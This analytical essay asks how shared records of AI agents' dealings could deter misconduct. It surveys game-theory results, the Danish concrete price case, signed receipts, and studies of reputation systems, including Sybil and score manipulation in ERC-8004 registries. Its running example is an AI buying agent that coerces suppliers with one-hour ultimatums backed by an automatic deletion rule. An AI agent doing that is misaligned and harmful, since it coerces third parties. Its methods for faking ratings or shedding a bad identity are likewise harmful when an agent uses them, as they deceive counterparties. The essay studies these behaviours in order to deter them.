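The economists Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky asked how little a record can contain and still support cooperation between strangers who will never meet again. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g, where g is the extra gain from cheating a cooperator, and the cooperator loses l.

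In the model that Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, set out, each player's record is a count of that player's own defections. New players start at zero. Now and then a player who cooperated gets a mark by mistake. When two players meet, each sees the other's count and nothing else, and both cooperate only if both counts are below a threshold K. Clark and colleagues show that this simple rule can sustain cooperation, with every player strictly preferring to follow it, when

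g < l/(1 + l).

In their example, g is 0.5 and l is 2.5, so the right-hand side is about 0.714 and the condition holds. As lives grow long and mistakes rare, 0.714 is also the largest share of the population that can keep cooperating. Even in this favourable limit, more than a quarter of the players end up with bad records, and no one will cooperate with them.

A rough calculation for that limit shows where the condition comes from. Let m be the share of players with good records. A player with a good record earns 1 when it meets another player with a good record. When it meets a player with a bad record, both defect, so it earns 0 and gets a mark on its own record. This happens once every 1/(1 − m) meetings on average, so each mark it can still take without losing its good record is worth m/(1 − m) to it.

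When a player one mark short of the threshold meets a bad partner, it must still prefer to defect rather than accept the loss l to protect its record. The value of protecting the record, m/(1 − m), must therefore be less than l, so m must be less than l/(1 + l). A spare mark is worth less to a new player, because it matters only if the player lives long enough to use up the others, and only a share 1 − m of players do. Its value is (1 − m) × m/(1 − m), which is m. This must exceed g, or new players would cheat. So m must lie between g and l/(1 + l), which is possible only if g is less than l/(1 + l).

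For a plain count of offences to restrain cheating in trade, a cheat must do considerably more damage to a fair dealer than the cheat gains. A forced discount mostly moves money from seller to buyer, so the damage and the gain may be close, and a plain count of ultimatums may then fail. Breaking a contract at the last minute often does much more damage than the profit it brings. The model is a limited guide here because its players are all alike, while a manufacturer and its suppliers can hurt each other to very different degrees.

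If the threshold K is too low, mistakes alone push almost everyone over it, and if it is too high, players with clean records can cheat freely until they come close. For any fixed K, nearly all players would end up with bad records if they lived long enough. Software agents could reach that point quickly. An agent that makes 10,000 deals with one false entry per thousand will collect about ten undeserved marks, so a threshold that suits a firm making 50 deals a year would wrongly label the agent a cheat.

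### What readers should see about a defection

Another weakness of a plain count is that it treats retaliation like any other defection. If a buyer cheats a supplier and the supplier then refuses to honour its quote to that buyer, both get the same mark. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study players who each see a few randomly drawn past actions of their partner, when a small fraction of players follow fixed habits whatever the payoffs. They find that these habitual players are enough to make several earlier proposals for sustaining cooperation fail.

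When players see a sample of at least two of a partner's past actions, cooperation can survive if defecting gains less against a cooperator (g) than against a defector (l). Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no defections and defects against one whose sample shows two or more, and some players also defect after seeing one. If g is greater than l, defecting gains the most against partners who are likely to cooperate. Partners expect an agent that always defects to defect again, which makes them more inclined to cooperate with it, so everyone ends up defecting.

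Heller and Mohlin also vary what players see. In one version they learn only whether a past deal ended in conflict, because outsiders can't tell who was at fault. Cooperation then survives if g is less than (l + 1)/2. In the version that works for every prisoner's dilemma, players see only how a partner treated people who cooperated, not people who defected. This helps because players can then punish a cheat without spoiling their own records. In the buying agent's market, an entry for a supplier that broke off talks would need to show whether it did so after an ultimatum. Otherwise the record would discourage suppliers from standing up to threats.

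### Why noise and large numbers work against a record

Many markets already publish information about dealings as averages and totals, but these do little to restrain anyone in a large market. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, explain why by measuring how much one player's action can change the news that others receive. They use a definition from data protection called differential privacy, which news meets if changing one player's action alters the probability of any given report by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant γ.

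Future punishment deters an act only to the extent that the act makes punishment more likely. Suppose payoffs in each round run from 0 to 1 and γ is zero. Then punishment can outweigh a one-round gain of at most (e^ε − 1) × d/(1 − d), with the same d as before. If d is 0.95, this limit is about 0.19 when ε is 0.01 and about 0.019 when ε is 0.001, which would deter almost nothing. In many games where each player has only a small effect on the others, ε and γ shrink towards zero as the number of players grows. Players then behave nearly as they would if they met only once.

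A record that names the agent mostly avoids this problem, because an entry about the manufacturer depends on what the manufacturer did, no matter how many other firms are trading. But the problem returns if the record publishes only blurred totals to protect confidentiality. A figure such as "2% of deals in this market involved an ultimatum" would add no restraint on the buying agent.

### A reputation for carrying out threats

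So far, L has been a cost, but it could also be a gain if suppliers that read about the ultimatum gave in more easily when their turn came. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls reputation "dual-use" for this reason, and economists worked out the mechanism for chain stores in the early 1980s.

Suppose a chain faces one possible rival in each of many towns in turn. If a rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market or start a ruinous price war. A price war costs the chain money too, but it might deter rivals in later towns. The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that fully informed rivals should not be deterred. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. The rival in the second-last town knows that a price war there would therefore change nothing later, so it enters as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights.

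Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that this no longer holds if each rival can see what happened in the earlier towns and thinks there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. A chain that dislikes price wars will then imitate one that enjoys them, because giving way once would reveal its dislike to every later rival. When a rival gains as much from a shared market as it loses in a price war, rivals who put that chance at one in ten stay out as long as at least four towns remain. If they put it at one in a thousand, they stay out as long as more than ten remain.

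In the supplier case, refusing the buying agent's demand corresponds to opening a shop, and dropping the supplier corresponds to the price war. Suppose the agent deals with its 20 suppliers one at a time, and each can see how the earlier ones fared. If the suppliers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the software really will drop anyone who refuses, roughly the first ten will give in. Suppliers have much more reason to suspect this of software with a rule that deletes suppliers automatically than of a human buyer.

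Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar results with a firm that is certain to lose money on every price war. They also found that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it, so its value rises with a longer future or a higher d. This complicates the restraint condition, because the same factor makes a good reputation valuable. An agent with many deals ahead of it has the most to lose from a reputation for harshness if suppliers avoid it, and the most to gain if they give in. Milgrom and Roberts mention ocean shipping, where British and American government studies early in the last century found many cases of "fighting ships" that undercut newcomers. They admit that it is hard to tell how many of those price cuts were meant to deter future rivals.

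In both models the threat mostly works without anyone carrying it out. Milgrom and Roberts show that as rivals' doubts become very small, the probability of a price war falls towards zero, but the probability that the threat keeps rivals out does not. A record listing only the suppliers a buyer had dropped would therefore make a successful bully look blameless, because its suppliers would all have given in.

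To include these reactions in the restraint condition, suppose that a share s of the suppliers that read about an ultimatum concede 10 more per deal, while the rest charge 10 more as before. The average cost per deal then falls from 10 to 10 × (1 − 2s). With complete coverage and every supplier reading the record, the ultimatum is unprofitable only if s is below about 0.24. If more than half of the readers concede, exposure makes the ultimatum more profitable than secrecy would, and a better record increases that profit.

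There are reasons to doubt that things would go so badly. The models depend on later rivals seeing every earlier move, including the times when the chain gave way. A buyer that gives in to one supplier over a private channel can still look tough to the other nineteen. With a shared record, they all learn that it gave in, and in Kreps and Wilson's model every later rival then enters. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that even if every rival knows the chain is soft, it may still fight as long as the rivals aren't sure that the others know. A record that all suppliers can read, and know that the others can read, removes that uncertainty too.

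Suppliers can also build reputations. If a supplier's refusal is visible, other buyers may be less likely to give it an ultimatum. Kreps and Wilson examine a single rival that faces the chain repeatedly, where the chain is also unsure how tough the rival is. Each side then has a reputation to protect, and the result is a game of chicken in which both may take losses round after round until one gives in. Reputations on both sides would make threats less attractive. But two agents that know their conduct is on record also have a reason not to back down, which could produce more of the failed deals that people worry commitment races will cause.

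Secrecy does not make threats harmless. Without a reputation, the buying agent can still frighten one supplier at a time if it can prove that a deletion rule binds it. A shared record is most likely to help a bully when this is hard to prove and past conduct is the best evidence of what the agent will do.

### Published prices and the Danish concrete case

Making transaction prices public can also hurt buyers. Sellers that want to keep prices high without a formal agreement have to trust one another not to offer secret discounts. Each is tempted to offer them because they win customers and the other sellers may never find out. If prices are public, the other sellers see a discount at once and match it, so there is little reason to offer one.

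Price transparency backfired in Denmark's ready-mixed concrete market. Manufacturers published list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which were often large. The Danish Competition Council thought that more openness would help builders shop around, so in October 1993 it decided to collect invoice prices for two grades of concrete at 18 production sites in three regions and publish each firm's prices roughly every quarter. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that the average price of the two grades rose by 19% between January and October 1994. Consumer prices rose by 1.9% over about the same period.

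The changes around Aarhus, Denmark's second-largest city, were sharper. The Council published January's prices on 8 April and April's on 5 July. Between April and July, the four plants that served the city raised their prices by 20 to 25%, then held them roughly steady. The variation in the plants' prices around their average fell from up to 30% early on to 2 to 4% by the end, and the largest discounts disappeared.

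Albaek and colleagues consider other explanations for the price rise. A shortage is an unlikely cause. Concrete output in 1994 was almost 20% higher than the year before, as construction recovered from a recession, but it had been more than 50% higher still in 1987, when plants used only about 41% of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly moved, and cement became cheaper. The study cannot compare prices with and without publication, because the Council would not release its earlier data and there were no figures for regions where it published nothing. It also lacked figures on individual firms' costs. Publication is still the most plausible cause, given how quickly prices changed in Aarhus and how they converged. The Council gave up on publication in December 1996, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because the actual prices had gone up.

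In the buying agent's market, the effect of recording an ultimatum depends on which details the entry includes. An entry reading "this buyer demanded a 20% cut within the hour, and the supplier agreed" warns other suppliers about the buyer, but it also shows them what a competitor now charges. Economists generally regard secret discounts as a sign of healthy competition between a few large sellers, and a buyer that presses for them often benefits its customers. If the record makes every concession public, suppliers may stop making them, even when a buyer asks politely.

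### When colluding firms prefer secrecy

Openness doesn't always help firms collude, though the Danish case supports the usual view that it does. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes cartels that deliberately hid their members' figures from one another. In a graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that they learned only the total. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and plastics sent their figures to an intermediary, which returned only totals.

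Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of better information in a cartel. It helps members catch cheats and set the best joint price for current conditions, but it also shows a would-be cheat where and when cheating is most profitable. In the cartels they model, each firm keeps to its home market. Members would notice an intruder anyway, and each knows its own market well enough to set prices there. Better information about the other markets therefore mainly helps a firm planning to invade them, and the cartel holds together more easily without it.

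A real bidding cartel seems to have followed the same logic. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a ring that chose one member to win each auction. When the ring feared that a member might defect, it kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the other members. A member that wanted to undercut the winner then had to guess how low to bid, and might break the agreement and still lose the auction.

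A market of AI agents could resemble either case, depending on how the sellers would collude. Published prices probably help suppliers keep prices up if they all compete for the same orders, as the concrete makers around Aarhus did, but may tempt them to break their agreement if they have divided up the customers. The designer of a record can't count on knowing which applies, because colluding firms keep their methods secret.

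An operator that alone can read the full record could use it to help sellers keep prices high. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies sellers that rely on a shared intermediary, such as a pricing algorithm, for information about demand or costs. To maximise the sellers' joint profit, the intermediary should report some conditions and conceal others, and in some conditions prices end up above what a monopolist would charge. A marketplace operator that earns a commission on sales could have similar incentives if it held the record of all the agents' dealings.

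### Which acts lose from exposure

Whether exposure restrains an act depends on how the people who learn of it respond. The table lists likely responses to acts that an agent's record might include.

| Act | Likely reaction of counterparts who learn of it | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to pay, or breaking an agreement | Ask for payment in advance, or deal with someone else | Discourages the act |
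| Ultimatum, read by suppliers with other customers | Raise quotes, avoid relying on this buyer | Discourages it, if coverage and readership are high enough |
| Ultimatum, read by suppliers that depend on this buyer | Give in sooner | Encourages it |
| Backing down from a threat | Refuse the next threat | Makes bluffing less profitable, but makes backing down more costly |
| Refusing a threat | Threaten this supplier less often | Encourages refusal, at the risk of more broken deals |
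| Retaliating against a cheat | Mistake it for cheating | Discourages punishment, unless the entry shows the cause |
| Secret discount | Rival sellers match it; other buyers ask for the same | Usually discourages discounts and raises prices |

The case for exposing broken agreements is the strongest, because a supplier that asks a bad payer for money in advance protects itself whatever the other suppliers do. Raising a quote to punish a buyer for its ultimatums works only if other suppliers do the same, and those that don't expect ultimatums themselves have little to gain by trying. L is probably much larger for broken promises than for hard threats, so the coverage needed to restrain the two will differ.

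It is uncertain whether visibility deters ultimatums. Suppliers with several large customers can respond to a buyer's bad record by accepting less of its business or signing shorter contracts. Either response makes sense for a supplier acting alone and would hurt the buyer. Suppliers that can't replace the buyer are likely to give in. Exposure therefore works best on agents whose counterparts have alternatives, and a buyer that dominates its market may benefit when its threats become known.

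Prices can often stay out of the record without weakening it much. A supplier can learn whether a buyer makes final demands with one-hour deadlines, and whether it follows through on them, without knowing how much the last supplier conceded.

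## What a shared record has to contain

To deter threats, a record has to include some of the bargaining that came before a payment, because payments alone don't show whether anyone made a threat. Suppose the manufacturer pays one supplier $500,000 a year, and its buying agent gets the price down to $400,000 by threatening to close the account for good within the hour. A log of payments would show a customer that pays $400,000 a year on time, just as it would if the supplier had offered a 20% discount in return for a longer contract. If the supplier refuses and loses the account, the payments stop, as they also do when a product is discontinued.

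### Seven fields for one ultimatum

Seven fields would give a later supplier most of what it needs. The table fills them in for the buying agent's ultimatum.

| Field | Entry | What a reader would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The manufacturer's buying agent and the supplier's agent, with the firms behind them | Whose conduct this was |
| Offer | The supplier's standing quote, valid for another month | Whether the demand broke into an existing arrangement |
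| Demand | 20% below the quote, for the same goods on the same terms | Whether the buyer offered anything in return |
| Stated consequence | Permanent removal from the supplier list, by automatic rule | Whether this was a threat or a request |
| Deadline | 60 minutes | Whether the supplier had time to consult anyone |
| Outcome | The supplier accepted after 48 minutes | Whether the threat worked |
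| Dispute | The manufacturer claims that the supplier had delivered late twice | The other side's account |

The stated consequence and the deadline separate an ultimatum from ordinary haggling, in which a buyer can walk away and come back.

If the supplier refuses, the outcome field should also show whether the buyer then closed the account or kept ordering. If the buyer kept ordering, the threat was a bluff.

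The dispute field protects suppliers as well as buyers. A supplier that broke off talks after an ultimatum can record the ultimatum there, so readers won't mistake its retaliation for cheating.

To keep prices out of the record, the demand could appear as a percentage, or as a band such as "more than 10%".

Someone has to turn messages into fields. A2A messages can carry structured data, so a protocol could define a form for final demands, with fields for the consequence and the deadline. But a buying agent can avoid the form by writing in plain text that it is settling its supplier list at three o'clock, and the supplier will understand this as a final demand. The record then has to keep the original words or rely on a person or a language model to classify them, and the person or model may misread a hint.

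### How a two-party receipt works

The strongest entry is a two-party receipt, which both sides sign. It relies on digital signatures and hashes, both standard tools. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. For the ultimatum, the exchange could run as follows.

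1. The supplier's agent sends its quote with a deal number and the time, and signs the message.
2. The buying agent sends its demand, the consequence and the deadline. It includes the fingerprint of the quote and signs the whole message.
3. The supplier's agent signs an acknowledgement that contains the fingerprint of the demand and the time it arrived. The hour starts then.
4. The supplier's agent accepts or refuses, and signs its answer along with the fingerprint of everything so far.
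5. Both agents sign a closing statement that fills in the seven fields, and either one can submit it to the shared record.

The signature in the second step matters most because it lets the supplier prove what the buying agent demanded, even if the manufacturer never signs anything again. If the supplier accepts and the two firms part on good terms, only the closing statement has to reach the record, and the messages can stay in the firms' own systems.

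The fingerprints make selective quoting harder. Suppose the supplier had threatened that morning to stop deliveries unless the manufacturer paid more. The buying agent's demand would contain the fingerprint of that threat, so if the supplier later produced only the demand, a reader would see that an earlier message was missing and could ask for it.

A signature proves who sent a statement, but the statement can still be false. The buying agent might demand 20% off and also require the supplier to sign a closing statement calling it a volume discount. A supplier with 12 minutes left would probably agree. Software that fills in the closing statement directly from the messages would make this harder. The supplier would also still have the signed demand, though it might never show it to anyone.

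### When one side refuses to sign

The buying agent could send its ultimatum unsigned. The protocol could require suppliers' software to ignore unsigned demands, and if nearly all suppliers did so, an unsigned threat would have no effect. But a supplier that depends on the manufacturer will read the message anyway.

The supplier's agent could also decline to acknowledge the demand so that it can later claim the demand never arrived. The buying agent can then show that it sent a message, but not that anyone received it. If an intermediary carried the message, the intermediary's record of the delivery time could settle whether it arrived.

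The closing statement causes the most trouble, because one side has to sign last and can decide whether a complete receipt will exist. A manufacturer could sign after every courteous deal but never after giving an ultimatum, and a record that accepted only complete receipts would then contain only its good behaviour.

The record should therefore also accept entries with one signature and label them as such. For example, an entry might contain a supplier's report of an ultimatum, the buyer's signed demand, and a note that the buyer has not confirmed the outcome. Showing how many deals each party has left unsigned would also help. That number is weak evidence on its own, since a malicious supplier could open sham negotiations with a buyer just to list it as refusing to sign, but a buyer with 40 unsigned deals across 15 established suppliers would need to explain them.

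### One supplier's word against the buyer's

A supplier might invent an ultimatum to damage a customer that left it, or to gain leverage in a negotiation. If buyers sign their demands, the supplier would have to steal the buyer's key to forge one. But if the alleged threat came by telephone or in an unsigned message, the other 19 suppliers have only one firm's word against another's. Punishing every accused buyer would reward invented complaints, while ignoring accusations would let real offenders escape.

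Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, asked how much players must see of one another for a group to do well. In their model, only some of the others can observe each player, but everyone can make public announcements about what they saw. They found that two observers per player are enough to sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure with the rest of the group against it, provided players care about the future almost as much as the present.

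Two observers are better than one because the group can compare their accounts. Suppose both must announce at the same moment what they saw, and the group penalises both if they disagree. Then an observer who expects the other to tell the truth does best by telling the truth too.

The result shows only that a good arrangement exists. If two observers each expect the other to keep quiet, the same penalty for disagreeing will lead both to keep quiet. The players must also hear the announcements, but the manufacturer's suppliers currently do not.

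When a buying agent threatens a supplier over a private channel, the supplier is the only observer. A platform that carries the messages could be a second, as long as it doesn't depend heavily on the buyer's business. The buyer's signature on a message would also help corroborate the supplier's account, since the supplier can't produce it alone. Inspection may be another way to get evidence. In a later paper, *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2002) let players see everything about one another at a cost. With public announcements, the players could again sustain any outcome in the interior of the feasible and acceptable range. An industry body might therefore pay somebody to check a share of the dealings instead of putting a witness in every one.

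The parties field matters for a similar reason. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied players on a network who see their own results but not what their neighbours did. Even when they can talk freely, they can sustain the full range of cooperative outcomes only if no two players have the same set of neighbours. Twenty suppliers that sell only to the manufacturer do not meet this condition, because the manufacturer is the only neighbour each of them has. If one supplier secretly harmed the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could see only that its overall results had worsened, it could not tell which supplier was responsible. Entries that name both parties to each deal avoid this problem.

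Rating services deal with false accusations by collecting many reports about the same agent. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built one called Cairn, which agents can consult before they use a tool, a data source or another agent, and where they can submit a rating afterwards. In simulations, some agents slandered their peers by giving them all the lowest score. The service wrongly flagged almost no honest agents until the slanderers approached half the population, when it flagged nearly all the honest agents.

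Cairn also limits the effect of any one rating. It gives each entity a score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5, and pulls the score back towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. The worst possible rating lowers an unrated agent's score only to 0.458. This protects the manufacturer from a single bad rating, whether it is false or honest. If 20 suppliers rate the buying agent at about the same time, and 19 give it full marks while the threatened one gives it zero, Cairn's formula puts the score at about 0.86. Without the ultimatum it would be about 0.90, a difference few suppliers would notice.

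Ratings in Cairn lose half their weight every three days, which suits an online tool that breaks on Monday and works again on Thursday. For a supplier that renews a contract once a year, a rating that recorded last year's threat would have almost no weight. Cairn also stores reviewers' written reasons, but complaints are harder to find than praise. In searches using descriptions of past tasks, the right entity appeared among the first five results 34% of the time if most of its ratings were bad, and 72% of the time otherwise. Fixed fields would help because a supplier could search directly for final demands with a deadline under two hours.

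### Records that follow the user's instructions

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a different set of records for AI agents in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent went wrong.

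Each participant would log its own part, and the requests would carry a shared identifier so that an auditor could combine the logs afterwards. The draft has four types of record, and the table shows what they might contain if the manufacturer adopted them.

| Record type | What it captures | Example from the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | A user's instructions and approvals, and conversations between agents | The purchasing manager's instruction to cut costs; the exchange with the supplier |
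| Action | A step that took effect in some system | The new order at the lower price |
| Delegation | Authority that one party passes to another, and its limits | Handing the negotiation to a second agent |
| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | The manager's permission to close supplier accounts |

An auditor would use these records to check whether the agent's behaviour matched the user's intent and the permissions in force at the time. If the purchasing manager had told the agent to get 20% off and drop anybody who refused, the auditor would find nothing wrong, because the check does not consider the supplier's interests. The interaction record might well include the text of the ultimatum, since that type covers dialogue between agents, but the sample records have no fields for a threat or a deadline.

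The draft would still be useful to suppliers in a dispute, because manufacturers that get caught will be tempted to blame a software error. Delegation and authorization records could show whether a manager had allowed the agent to close accounts, which bears on whether the same thing is likely to happen again.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want a separate service to keep the records, because an agent's log of its own behaviour can't settle an argument with outsiders. The September 2026 version of their draft adds an alternative in which each agent runs its own store and sends its records to the other agent's store over the connection they already share. The supplier would then hold the buyer's account of the negotiation, which is about half of a two-party receipt. They warn that this requires more trust in each agent's operator, who decides what the store sends. The draft also doesn't solve the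 case of a service that refuses to record what happened on its side.

The draft has no official standing. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a first meeting on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July 2026. The two researchers published their revised version two months later.

### Separate ratings for separate kinds of work

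A record can also publish judgements instead of facts. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) describe a system for marketplaces where agents fix bugs, write patches and audit software. They argue that a single score mixes largely unrelated skills, so their system would keep a separate "reputation card" for each type of work.

In one example, two agents compete for a job checking a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. The second has done only 50, at 88%, but it has also done 30 security audits, of which 85% succeeded according to expert reviewers. The first has done ten security tasks, and only automated scanners checked them. A single score would probably favour the first agent. Separate records of security work would favour the second, and the marketplace could turn the first away or ask it for a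 larger deposit.

Each entry on a card records the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an "integrity" field for later disputes or penalties. The strength field would also work well for bargaining, where a supplier's unsupported complaint would count least, a complaint with the buyer's signed demand attached would count more, and a receipt that both had signed would count most.

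Separate cards for payment and bargaining would also keep a buyer's prompt payments from obscuring its threats, because a supplier could see both.

Somebody has to decide whether each dealing succeeded, which is much easier for a bug fix than for a negotiation. The manufacturer, for example, presumably considers its ultimatum a success, but its counterpart may not. More cards also mean fewer entries on each, so a new agent looks unknown for longer. Chishti and colleagues list several open problems, including measuring the strength of a check and stopping agents and reviewers from colluding. They haven't yet built or tested the system.

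### What people wrote in the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, the proposed standard for public registries of agents, is the largest trial so far of an open shared record. Any address on the blockchain can leave feedback about an agent, except those of the agent's registered owner and operators. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and the agent doesn't have to confirm that they did. Each entry has a number and two free-text tags that name what the number measures, and it can link to a file with details such as proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke their entries, which marks them without deleting them, and anyone can add a reply.

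*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. The third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet running on any of them. The researchers also tested whether the ratings came from "Sybil" identities, meaning many false identities controlled by one party.

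| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Entries without payment or task evidence | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score across 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
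| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged entries | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the numbers can't be compared with one another. Some reviewers rated agents from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same tag. On Base, 730 entries gave an agent's revenue, with values in the thousands. The contract's built-in summary returns a plain average, which may mix revenue with ratings if the reader doesn't filter by tag.

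A plain average is also easy to move. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, one new rating of (n + 1) × t − n × m brings the average to any target t, and the contract accepts values up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Suppose the buying agent has 19 ratings of 100 and one of 0 from the threatened supplier, for an average of 95. A single rating of 179 from a new address would raise the average to 99. If the registry capped ratings at 100, reaching 99 would take 80 more ratings of 100. At the median cost on Base, those would cost the manufacturer about 22 cents in total, compared with the $100,000 it earned from the ultimatum.

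Attacks on these scores may not earn much in practice yet. Among agents on Base to which the researchers could trace x402 payments, the median had received 70 cents in total. That is still 259 times what it costs to move the agent's score, and the true totals are probably higher because many payments go to shared accounts that the researchers could not assign to a particular agent.

### Evidence and false reviewers

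Only 0.6% of the feedback on Base came with a proof of payment, and that feedback was little better than the rest. The funding test flagged 92.6% of the entries with proof as Sybil, the same share as among those without evidence. The registry doesn't check these proofs, so a reviewer can enter anything. Even a genuine proof may not show who did the work. Of 669 entries that quoted a payment identifier, 668 pointed to payments into one marketplace's shared escrow account, which holds clients' money until a job is finished.

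Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid from a different address or by other means, but that seems unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

To find Sybils, the researchers traced which address first sent each reviewer money and grouped reviewers whose funds led back to the same source. One source on BNB Smart Chain funded 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 entries about 312 agents. Nearly three-quarters of those entries gave a score of 70.

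The test misses reviewers whose first money came from a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The researchers examined these reviewers separately and traced 80 addresses on Base to one operator. Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses made no further transactions.

False ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, flagged entries raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

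Shared funding is only indirect evidence of a common owner. The test excludes smart contracts as funders, but a currency exchange that pays its customers from an ordinary account would make thousands of unrelated people appear to share an owner. An operator who funds each address from a different source escapes the test. The largest groups are very likely automated, given their repeated scores and short lives. The overall percentages are much less certain, and they don't measure what share of reviewers lied, since one company might run several reviewers that rate agents honestly.

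An agent's reputation on one blockchain also did little to predict its reputation on another. The correlation between average scores was 0.05 for the 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 agents with feedback on both Ethereum and Base. Neither differs significantly from zero, but with only 28 agents a correlation would have to reach about 0.37 to pass the usual significance test, so the Ethereum result can't rule out a modest link. Nearly all the scores on BNB Smart Chain lay between 90 and 100, which leaves little variation to compare, and the researchers relied on agents' own claims to match them across chains. The tags also differ between chains, so much of the mismatch may come from reviewers measuring different things.

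The study also covers only three blockchains over about three and a half months. It checked the registration files only at the end of that period, so an agent whose file was unavailable that day may have worked earlier. It doesn't show that manipulated scores caused anyone to lose money.

### Repairs to the ERC-8004 design

The researchers recommend six changes, which they haven't built or tested. They start with identity, proposing a standard test of whether an agent is live so that directories can hide placeholders.

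For the feedback itself, they propose a public list of tags that sets each tag's unit and range. They would replace the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values, and limit how much each reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

They would also require each entry to cite a settled payment or an attested task, or at least have the record show how many entries do. Changing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example through a deposit that reviewers lose if their review is successfully disputed. They would limit influence per principal instead of per address, and extend the ban on rating one's own agent to every address the owner has funded.

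Typed values and a cap on repeated ratings would help any shared record, but the median would be a poor way to record threats. The buying agent with 19 ratings of 100 and one of 0 has a median of 100, so the threatened supplier's 0 has no effect on it. Because ultimatums are rare and serious, a count of well-supported reports would show them better than any average.

The rule about payments also needs an exception. A supplier that refused the ultimatum and lost the account has no new payment to cite, and may have no completed task. If the registry accepted a signed demand as evidence, that supplier could still file a report. Requiring a deposit might discourage false accusers, but it would also discourage a small supplier that has just lost its largest customer.

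Evidence of payment alone can't keep out fake praise. The manufacturer could set up a shell company, pay it for imaginary brackets and have it leave a glowing review, backed by a real payment and two valid signatures. The manufacturer would get its money back, less a small fee.

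## Tying the record to an identity that cannot be dropped

A shared record that lists every ultimatum the manufacturer's buying agent has made, each with two signatures, won't restrain the agent if it can return the next day under another name. Dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one is called whitewashing, and it is older than AI agents. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, retell a newspaper report about a woman who invented illnesses and abuse in an online support group. Each time the members found her out, she joined another group.

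### What a fresh name costs

In the running example, an ultimatum gains the buying agent 100 (in thousands of dollars), and a record that every supplier reads costs it 190 in worse terms later. Suppose suppliers are also wary of unknown buyers and charge them 5 more on each of their first 10 deals. A new identity then costs 50, or about 38 if the agent discounts later deals at 0.95 as before. An agent with a bad record will pay this to avoid losing 190, so even a complete record can't cost it more than 50, and it keeps at least half of what the ultimatum earned.

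Suppliers could make new names more expensive by treating newcomers worse. Suppose q × r, the share of harsh acts that reach the record times the share of suppliers that act on it, is 0.54, which is just enough to restrain agents when names are permanent. The total penalty on a newcomer then has to exceed 100/0.54, or about 185. Suppliers would have to charge every newcomer about 18.5 extra on each of its first 10 deals, including newcomers that have never threatened anybody.

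A forfeitable bond puts less of the burden on honest firms. The agent deposits money with a third party, which keeps it if the agent breaks the rules. (Blockchain markets call this staking.) An agent caught making an ultimatum loses the bond, B, and pays 50 for a new name, so the ultimatum doesn't pay when

0.54 × (50 + B) > 100,

which requires a bond of about 135. An honest buyer gets the money back when it leaves, so it loses only the return it could have earned elsewhere, which at 5% a year is about 7.

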